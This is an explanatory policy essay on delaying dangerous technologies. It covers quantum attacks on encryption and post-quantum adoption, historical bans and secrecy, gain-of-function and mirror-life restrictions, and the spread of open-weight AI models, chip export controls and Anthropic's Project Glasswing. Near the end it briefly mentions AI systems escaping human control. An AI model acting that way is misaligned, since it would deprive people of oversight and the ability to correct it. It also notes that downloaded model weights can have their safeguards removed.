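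| Estimate | What it breaks | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | About 20 minutes |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
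| Oratomic, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 10,000 | Probably slow at first |

The machines towards the bottom of the table need fewer qubits but may not be easier to build. Babbush and colleagues assume hardware like a scaled-up version of Google's existing chips. They say Pinnacle would need to link each qubit to ten others and would use error-correcting codes that still lack efficient decoders. They think half a million ordinary qubits may well be easier to build than Pinnacle. The cat-qubit estimate assumes that a qubit can go about 100 years without one of the two main kinds of error, which is far longer than anyone has measured. If a qubit could go only an hour without that error, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits.

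No existing machine comes close to these requirements. According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), the large machines of 2026 have roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and researchers have demonstrated at most about a hundred logical ones. But much of the recent fall in the requirements came from better algorithms and error correction, without new hardware. A forecast of the danger based only on the number of qubits in existing machines would have missed it. Cloudflare similarly argues that hardware, error correction and software advance separately, and that progress in each multiplies the effect of the others.

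Publishing such estimates is itself a way to speed up protection, because people who think the danger is remote put off switching. But a full description of a better attack also helps attackers. Babbush and colleagues therefore kept their quantum circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that they possess circuits of the stated size. The proof reveals almost nothing about how the circuits work. Żarski and colleagues report that other researchers openly published a construction requiring comparable resources about three months later.

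### How many have switched

Measurements of adoption differ enormously, partly because they count different things:

- Cloudflare reported in April 2026 that over 65% of the human traffic it receives used quantum-resistant encryption.
- *Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors* (2026) covers 4,665 British organisations. Of the web services that the researchers could reach, 44.0% supported it, but only 6.4% of the email services did.
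- Haque, Vinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS*, tested 10,000 internet addresses for each of seven protocols. Only 11% of organisations supported it for secure web connections, and for five of the other six protocols the figure was under 5%.

A few popular sites and browsers account for most web traffic, so traffic can look well protected while most organisations have done nothing. Adoption also depends heavily on a few suppliers. In the British data, one provider ran 69.7% of the web services that supported the new encryption, and only about 13% of all reachable services both supported it and used a different provider.

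This suggests that persuading large intermediaries to turn protection on by default is an easy way to speed up adoption. In 2022, two years before the standards were final, Cloudflare turned it on for all the websites it serves, and its customers didn't have to do anything. Persuading each customer separately would have taken far longer.

Signatures are much further behind. The British study found no quantum-resistant certificates. Żarski and colleagues conclude that organisations can switch key exchange now at little cost, and that authentication remains the hard part. Adding a new signature method isn't enough, because an attacker can trick a system into using the old one for as long as the system still accepts it. After turning off the old method, an organisation also has to replace every password and access token that the old system might have exposed, and it depends on suppliers who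 have to do the same. Cloudflare expects this to take years.

For a long time there was little reason to hurry the switch to quantum-resistant signatures, because Mosca's inequality allows more time for signatures than for encryption. But if a quantum computer is only a few years away, the signature switch, which is slower, becomes the more urgent one. A forged signature could let an attacker install malicious software through a trusted update system.

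Standards have probably done most of what they can to speed up the adoption of post-quantum key exchange, which widely used software such as OpenSSL and Java now supports. *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet* (2026) found that 50.7% of the domains it covered were still fully vulnerable, and attributed the delay mainly to operational, economic and compatibility problems. Many organisations, for instance, keep older protocols running to support old devices, a problem that more research on algorithms would not fix.

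### What deadlines can achieve

Governments have set deadlines to speed up the move to quantum-resistant cryptography. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, requires the US government's most valuable and sensitive civilian systems to use quantum-resistant key establishment by the end of 2030 and quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. These deadlines are four to five years earlier than the 2035 target set in 2022 (The Hacker News, 2026). The rest of the federal government is still working towards 2035, according to The Quantum Space's *PQC Migration* (2026).

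In October NIST published its plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that the plan warns that the deadlines "leave little margin". *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) says that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size after 2030.

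Coker lists milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems in Canada, Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom. TechRadar's *The quantum countdown* gives later target dates of 2034 for the G7 and 2035 for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare are aiming for 2029.

Mosca's inequality shows what these dates would achieve. Take information that must stay secret for ten years, count from the end of 2026, and assume that an attacker records everything. The table gives the number of years of traffic that the attacker could read too soon:

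| Switch complete by the end of | Quantum computer at the end of 2031 | End of 2035 | End of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 2030 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| 2035 | 14 | 10 | 5 |

The first date is plausible, since Coker reports warnings from Microsoft and other technology companies that a suitable machine could arrive within five years. In that case, bringing the deadline forward from 2035 to 2030 protects five more years of traffic but still leaves nine years exposed. Even an organisation that switched today could not protect five years of messages that an attacker may already have recorded. It would protect everything it sent from then on, which is why NIST advises starting with data that are especially sensitive or must stay secret for a long time.

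It is too early to say whether the deadlines will work. They bind government agencies, which are a small part of the internet. The order also directs officials to propose a rule requiring many federal contractors to comply by the end of 2030. Some of these contractors sell the same software to private customers. If they upgrade their ordinary products to keep the government's business, many of those customers will get the protection in a routine update.

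## Slowing down risky technologies

Deadlines for adopting quantum-resistant encryption bring a protection forward. The other way to lengthen the protective lead is to delay the danger, by banning a technology, keeping it secret, refusing to pay for it or persuading researchers to leave it alone. Sandberg looked at a long list of historical attempts and concluded that bans can work when:

1. the technology needs infrastructure that is large, expensive and visible, or its use is obvious;
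2. few people want it;
3. one body decides and enforces.

Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many regulators, developers or customers are involved. None of the bans he studied was completely effective. He also thinks research and commercial sales are easier to stop than the technology itself, because researchers need grants and a good reputation, and businesses avoid lawsuits.

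Here is a rough scoring of some of his cases:

| Technology | Large, costly or visible? | Few want it? | One body decides? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recreational drugs | No | No | No | Use is widespread after decades of enforcement |
| File sharing | No | No | No | It survives, though cheap streaming has reduced its appeal |
| Online gambling in the US | The payments are | No | Yes | The market stayed small for years |
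| Human reproductive cloning | Partly | Yes | No | The bans seem to have held |
| Weather weapons | Partly | Yes | No | Nobody has a useful one |

The last two successes are weak evidence that bans work. Hardly anyone wants to clone people, so laws against it have probably made almost no difference to the number of clones.

A 2006 US law barred banks and card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites, which was much easier than policing millions of gamblers. In 2018 the Supreme Court allowed states to legalise sports betting, and within a few years Americans were betting large sums online. So the demand had probably existed all along, and the restrictions delayed a large legal market by about a decade.

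### Technologies that people declined to pursue

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected cases in which people passed up technologies that seemed worth having. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, gave a similar list in a 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, including nuclear energy, geoengineering, gene drives and human genetic modification. Another of her examples is vaccines against group A streptococcus. She writes that American regulators banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s. She puts the bacterium's death toll at about 500,000 people a year, so low demand can hardly explain the delay.

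The collection is good evidence against the view that people always build whatever is useful. It can't be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out the attempts that failed. Twenty cases of restraint would be impressive among 30 attempts but not among 1,000, and nobody has counted the attempts. The collection may also miss some successes, because technologies abandoned early leave little for historians to find. Many of the entries are technologies that people have declined to pursue so far, which is compatible with Bostrom's completion conjecture.

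### Secrecy

In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues in America and Europe to stop publishing on the neutrons that uranium releases when it splits, because he feared that Germany would build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, in March and April. The American physicists then saw little point in holding back their own papers. German scientists wrote to their government about nuclear explosives that April. Szilard's plan met none of Sandberg's conditions, because the experiments were cheap, the results were exciting, and the plan required every capable laboratory to agree.

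Leo Szilard had more success in promoting secrecy in 1940, when the war had made American physicists more cautious and a committee began to screen papers on fission before journals printed them. Enrico Fermi had found that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, making it suitable for a reactor. At Szilard's urging, he did not publish the result. In Germany, Walther Bothe got a misleading result from impure graphite, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Secrecy may therefore have slowed the Germans, though their project was also short of money and political support. But it also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

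The best measurements of the effects of secrecy come from American patents. In July 1940 Congress allowed the Patent Office to order inventors to keep their applications secret. Inventors had no right of appeal, and from 1941 they faced up to two years in prison for disobeying. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the more than 11,000 orders that followed, about one for every 25 patents filed, in fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The office cancelled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945, except those on nuclear energy, which Gross leaves out.

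Officials had picked the important inventions to keep secret, and secret patents later received more than one and a half times as many citations as others of the same type and year. He therefore compared inventions that were secret for years with ones that were secret for months. Secret patents filed in 1945 were kept secret for less time than those filed in 1940 or 1941. They were also nearly 15% more likely to be cited later, relative to ordinary patents of the same age and field, according to a summary of an earlier version of his study by the NBER (2019), an American economics research organisation. Longer secrecy seems to have meant less follow-on work.

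Gross also searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in patent titles during the war. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents were in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly. Secrecy therefore delayed these products by a few years at most. New terms from secret patents also rarely appeared in print before the war ended, so the orders kept the ideas out of public view.

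Conditions were about as favourable as a government could hope for, with one office in charge, criminal penalties and a war to justify them. The orders still did some damage, because firms that received many of them tended to leave the affected fields. This effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms and those without government research contracts. The method is also a blunt tool for DTD, because it delays radar as readily as weapons. It reaches only people who apply for patents, and governments now use it sparingly. Between 2005 and 2015, the US patent office issued 1,171 orders on 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000.

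### Withholding public money

A funder can delay research without making it illegal. Since 1996 US law has barred federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for work on embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body, but only on cell lines that already existed. Scientists who wanted to use newer lines had to find private money and often set up a separate laboratory. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his effort in the field as a result.

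Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured the effect in *Growing Stem Cells* by counting later papers, from the United States and elsewhere, that cited the core pre-policy papers on human embryonic stem cells. For comparison, they also counted papers citing early work on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that scientists discovered at about the same time and that the policy did not cover. American research on stem cells fell 35 to 40% short of the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007.

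The recovery was led by researchers at elite universities, who found other funding, and by some Americans who worked with partners in countries with looser rules. Several US states also began funding the research to keep it from moving abroad. Sandberg would expect a restriction to fail when, as in this case, demand is strong and there are many possible funders.

The effect on the field as a whole was probably small. If the United States did 40% of the world's research on these cells, and its output was 37.5% too low for three years, world output would have been 15% too low over that period. That is a loss of 0.45 years of work, or between five and six months. If scientists elsewhere did some of the missing research, the delay was even shorter. The estimate of 35 to 40% also depends on the comparison with RNA interference, a booming field whose discovery was recognized with a Nobel Prize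 in 2006. If that field grew unusually fast in the United States, the shortfall in stem cell research would look larger than it was.

### Banning weapons before anyone uses them

In October 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The ban came into force in 1998. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it the first time since 1868, when governments banned exploding bullets, that a weapon of military interest had been outlawed before anyone used it in battle.

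Blinding lasers were feasible, and there was some demand for them. A Chinese state company was already offering one at arms fairs in 1995. The protocol banning them may well have had an effect, although Sandberg describes overall interest in such weapons as low. It still allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily or blind sensors, which Sandberg sees as a partial way round the ban. Having these less harmful substitutes probably made it easier for governments to give up blinding lasers.

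The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention is weaker evidence because states have had little reason to break it. It forbids the military use of techniques such as weather control if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. The United States had seeded clouds during the Vietnam War with unreliable results, and nobody has since found a militarily useful way to control the weather. The treaty has held for almost 50 years, but we can infer little from that about whether states would comply if a reliable technique appeared.

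### Pauses in biology

In July 1974 a group of prominent biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the rules into formal guidelines in 1976. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a draft replacement that would cover all biological hazards and relax the rules for low-risk research (NIH 2026).

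Asilomar is the best example of researchers giving up something they badly wanted. But they gave it up for only about seven months, few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of those relied on public money. No known disaster has happened since then, but that doesn't show that the pause prevented one, because the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than many had feared.

The long dispute over gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new properties such as greater transmissibility, has been harder to settle. Influenza researchers paused some of it voluntarily for a year from January 2012. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It lifted that pause in December 2017 and began reviewing projects case by case.

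President Donald Trump ordered a new suspension in May 2025, along with a stricter policy. The deadlines passed without a new policy, as Reason (2025) reported that September. It was released on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for any research that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible pathogen, if the consequences for society could be serious. A single independent body will review projects that might fall under the ban. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

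Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspensions remain in force until the guidance and the reviewers are in place.

Creating one review body brings federally funded research closer to Sandberg's third condition. But the policy covers only federally funded research, and it exempts most purely computational work. Banning privately funded work would need new legislation, and the policy does not restrict what foreign governments fund.

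### What a delay costs

Some of the research that the American policy stops might have saved lives. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu, agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) says the policy will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. The policy exempts the development of vital medical products, but researchers may avoid a subject if they can't tell in advance what the rules allow.

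Even some supporters of stricter rules share this worry. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes one of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, as saying that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive".

A rule that delays a vaccine and the pathogen it protects against by the same amount of time does not increase the vaccine's head start, and people go without the vaccine's other uses during the delay.

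Research can also move. Let d be the share of the banned work that people carry on elsewhere, and r the number of times riskier each project is there. A ban lowers the total risk only if

d × r < 1.

If laboratories elsewhere are four times as likely to have an accident, the ban raises the overall risk once more than a quarter of the work moves to them. The stem cell restrictions pushed some research abroad without doing any particular harm, but moving research on dangerous pathogens could be harmful. The American policy is meant to prevent this. It bars funding for work in "countries of concern" and requires other foreign laboratories to meet American safety standards. That stops American grants from following the research, although scientists abroad may have other sources of money.

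### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making one. Immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and the scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. The group, which included two Nobel laureates, published a 299-page technical report alongside the article, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

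This case is an unusually good test of the two practical conditions for differential technology development, foresight and influence, because the technology does not exist yet. Estimates of how far off it is range from at least a decade to several decades.

The warning about mirror life could have come earlier. Five years before it, in 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, towards designing and building mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Most scientists who had thought about mirror life expected it to be harmless because it would interact so little with ordinary life. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay published with the warning, says that many of the researchers who had been working towards mirror life changed their minds after a fuller discussion and signed the warning. Even so, when the warning was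 published, nobody was close to building a mirror cell and little money had been spent.

People outside that group are less sure. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a poll of professionals who might one day carry out or regulate such research. In the poll, 34% said creating mirror life would be "very" or "extremely" risky, and 36% did not know. Only 27% wanted a ban at this stage on research aimed at making mirror organisms, while 31% opposed one and 42% were unsure. But 80% thought governments should already be considering rules.

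That much doubt would be a serious objection to banning a valuable technology, but it matters less here. NTI's *Risky Business* finds no practical benefit in mirror life, and delaying a technology that few people want does little harm even if the delay turns out to be a mistake. The possible medical uses come from individual mirror molecules. The scientists who issued the warning want work on those molecules to continue, along with research on the risks that does not bring mirror bacteria any closer. A ban broad enough to cover the molecules would sacrifice far more and need much better evidence.

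The response so far has been quick:

- In February 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Think Global Health, which published an account by some of the signatories, says that they know of no remaining scientist with that long-term goal.
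- The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a large private funder of research, has refused to pay for the creation of mirror organisms, according to Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*.
- In July 2026 the U.S. Government policy on high-risk research expressly included creating mirror organisms among the work that federal agencies may not fund.

The American government now refuses to fund work on mirror life, seven years after its first grants. Yet Huxiu reports that no government had banned the work by law as of September 2026, so the present restraint is voluntary. The newsletter SNS's *How Close Is Mirror Life Really?* (2026) says that one leading researcher did not sign a joint call for a moratorium, though this does not mean that he intends to build anything.

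Two of Sandberg's conditions hold for now. Hardly anyone wants mirror life, and making it would take a great deal of money and expertise. The second condition may not last. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing and that further progress could lower the cost and widen the range of people who might try. No single body has ever been able to decide for every country.

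Proposals for filling that gap differ mainly in their timing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments first, to prepare for stronger government action. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, want the United States to start on legislation and treaties in parallel, because these take so long. Starting early seems wiser, because treaties, like voluntary commitments, are easy to get while nobody has anything to lose by them.

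It is too early to say how much anyone has delayed the creation of mirror life. Few teams were working on it, so stopping them could have a large effect, but the field had little money and might have stalled anyway.

Restraint on mirror life would also have to last much longer than the restraint before Asilomar. The Milo Way's *Nuclear Before Trinity* (2026), a blog post comparing the two, points out that a ban on mirror life may need to be permanent. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone breaks the ban, it has a 74% chance of lasting 30 years and a 37% chance of lasting 100. The yearly chance will probably rise as the work gets cheaper.

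Delaying a technology is most useful when people can use the time to build a defence against it. The scientists who issued the warning think that countermeasures against mirror bacteria are feasible but would probably not prevent widespread harm, and Kalra and colleagues treat them only as a limited fallback. Unless the prospects for countermeasures improve, delay would not lead to adequate protection, so the aim has to be to prevent mirror life altogether.

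## Limits of control once a technology spreads

Nobody can steal or copy a technology that doesn't exist yet, such as mirror bacteria. Once a dangerous technology exists, people who want to delay the harm have to slow its spread. How well they can do this depends on what imitators need, which may be ideas, designs, materials and equipment, skills, or the finished product. Controlling one of these is enough if imitators can't do without it.

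Scarce physical things are the easiest to control, partly because stealing some doesn't enable the thief to make more. A thief who takes 1% of a plant's 1,000 kg of highly enriched uranium has 10 kg, less than half of the roughly 25 kg that international inspectors treat as enough for one bomb. Someone who steals a single copy of a program, however, can make as many more as he likes.

| What spreads | Nuclear weapons | Encryption | AI |
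|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Public since 1945 | In academic journals | Largely in published papers |
| Designs | Leaked early | Source code, easy to copy | Training methods, partly secret |
| Materials and equipment | Enriched uranium or plutonium, scarce | Ordinary computers | Advanced chips, scarce |
| Skills | Take years to learn | Common among programmers | Scarce, but people change employers |
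| Finished product | Every bomb needs new material | Copies cost nothing | Copies cost almost nothing, but running them takes chips |

### Nuclear weapons and encryption

The US government published an official account of the Manhattan Project in August 1945, which made the general principles of the atomic bomb public. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists tested a close copy in 1949. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few newly qualified physicists to design a bomb using only public sources, and they produced a credible design within about three years.

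The material remained the main obstacle to building a bomb. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and raising that share to about 90% takes a large industrial plant. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Controls on material weren't the only reason, since many countries that could have built a bomb relied on an ally's weapons or didn't want their own. The controls also sometimes failed, most famously when the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that non-proliferation has required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but considers it at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium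 is a physical bottleneck.

The United States also tried and failed to control the spread of encryption. For much of the 1990s its export rules treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies usually sold software abroad with weak keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found one such key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers.

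US export controls did not keep strong encryption inside the country. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators investigated him for three years and brought no charges. The controls covered software but not books, so MIT Press printed the program's source code in 1995, and two years later volunteers in Europe scanned a printed copy of a newer version and turned it back into working software. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The US government dropped most of the controls in 2000.

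Export rules on encryption had little chance of containing it, because the mathematics was public and the programs ran on ordinary computers. The rules mostly affected companies that obeyed them and those companies' customers. Encryption is largely a protective technology, so the policy delayed protection for ordinary users abroad, while anyone determined to hide messages could download PGP. Some of the damage outlasted the rules, as researchers showed in 2015 that attackers could still force many websites and browsers to fall back on the weaker export-grade keys.

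### Which parts of AI are scarce

AI, like nuclear weapons, depends on a scarce physical input, but a trained model is easy to copy. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make those chips or the machines that print them. The trained model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At half a byte per number, the file would take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Running the model at a useful speed still takes a server full of expensive chips, but people can rent one.

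Moonshot lets anyone download the weights of its AI model Kimi K3. Such a release is permanent, as the UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The developer of a closed model can monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, but people who have downloaded a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run copies in private. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that an approach modelled on nuclear safeguards is therefore no longer enough for AI that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

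Methods also spread when researchers publish papers or change jobs. A company can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's technology.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes two aims of policy in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). A government may care about the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at the time, or about a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Frontier models need more and more chips, so controlling chips can limit who builds them, but a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper to achieve. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed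 less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

### How far open-weight models trail

Several groups have measured how long it takes open-weight models to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collects its findings in *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

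| Measurement | General capability | Cyberattack skills |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | About 3 months | |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months | |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | About 6 months | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | | 6 to 7 months |

AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also let models attack simulated networks on their own. On one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

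It isn't clear whether the gap is narrowing. AISI's figures suggest that it shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch's later figure for cyber skills is near the top of AISI's newer range, and the two groups use different tests. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* argues that the real gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. If so, a measured lag of 4 to 7 months could really be close to 8 to 14 months. The post also notes that outside companies that host open models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

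A model that trails the frontier by a few months can still be substantially less capable. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four months behind can manage tasks about 55% as long as the frontier model can, and a model seven months behind can manage tasks about 36% as long. Newer models have since improved faster than that estimate.

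### How long a capability stays with a few developers

The price of using a given capability has fallen quickly. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2 four months later. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later. These figures are based on advertised prices and on tasks that were easy for both models, so they may overstate how cheap the hardest work has become. DeepSeek V4-Pro also did much worse than Opus 4.5 on the simulated network.

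The cost of training a model to a given level falls more slowly. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If the cost falls at the same rate, a group with budget b has to wait

wait = 8 months × log₂(C/b)

before it can train a model that first cost C. For a model that cost $100 million, a company with $50 million waits eight months and a group with $1 million waits 53 months, or about four and a half years. Cheaper chips would shorten both waits.

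In practice small groups do not have to wait that long, because companies with large budgets give their models away. Based on the combined measurements, a new cyber capability is exclusive to closed models for roughly four to seven months after release, plus any time the developers held the model back before releasing it. After that, anyone who can rent a suitable server can use the capability without safeguards. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year, so people may soon not need to rent a server.

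The four-to-seven-month wait therefore depends heavily on what a handful of companies choose to publish. If they all stopped releasing weights, and nobody stole any, small groups might have to wait years. Extending the wait is harder than this suggests, because the leading open-weight developers are mostly Chinese and have commercial reasons to publish, and a release by any one of them, or by a newcomer with enough money, would end it.

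### Chip export controls as a delay

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It is hard to measure how much this has delayed Chinese AI, because nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done without the controls. The policy has also changed several times, and smuggling has weakened it. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

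The open-weight lag gives a rough limit on how long the controls have delayed Chinese companies, since they make the models it measures. If those companies would otherwise have matched American ones, the controls have delayed them by at most four to seven months in cyber skills, or perhaps twice that if public benchmarks understate the gap. The delay may be shorter, because American companies had other advantages, such as an earlier start. It could be longer only if Chinese companies would otherwise have taken the lead. Either way, the controls do not seem to have delayed Chinese companies by years in any capability.

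A shortage of chips may limit how many people can use a good model more than it limits the quality of the best model. Toner thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many organisations can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she also rejects the argument that China would supply any country America refused, saying that China can't make enough chips.

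Toner told Wiblin in an interview that there has been very little agreement about what the controls are for. This makes it hard to say whether they have succeeded. A delay of a few months could matter in a close race between governments, but it does little against criminals, who can download the same Chinese models as everyone else. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* concludes that, as models spread, hardening the systems they could be used to attack matters more than keeping chips from adversaries.

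### Adaptation buffers

Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, but thinks that trying to stop models with this capability from spreading indefinitely would be invasive and ineffective. She suggests using the time before they become widely available to build defences. She calls this limited period an "adaptation buffer", because frontier models already show what attackers will soon be able to do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar proposal, arguing that controlling diffusion becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also blocks beneficial uses.

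If work starts on the first day of a six-month buffer, a defence that takes four months to put into use will be ready two months before the buffer ends, and one that takes nine months will be ready three months after.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, for example by keeping new models closed for a while, which Toner supports. People can also lengthen it by recognising the danger earlier, even before any model is fully capable of it. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Toner considered this forecast clear enough to justify starting work on vaccines, protective equipment and disease monitoring.

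She acknowledges that the plan could fail. AI might advance so fast that several dangers arrive at once. Someone might also find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving hardly any buffer. And she does not think adaptation would work well against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

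### Project Glasswing

Anthropic made the first large attempt to use such a buffer with its AI model Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* places it about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to about 50 partners, mostly organisations whose software many others rely on, so that they could repair their code first.

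By 22 May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 such projects, with these results for flaws of high or critical severity:

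| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that the model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Likely to prove real and serious, judging by a checked sample | About 3,900 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

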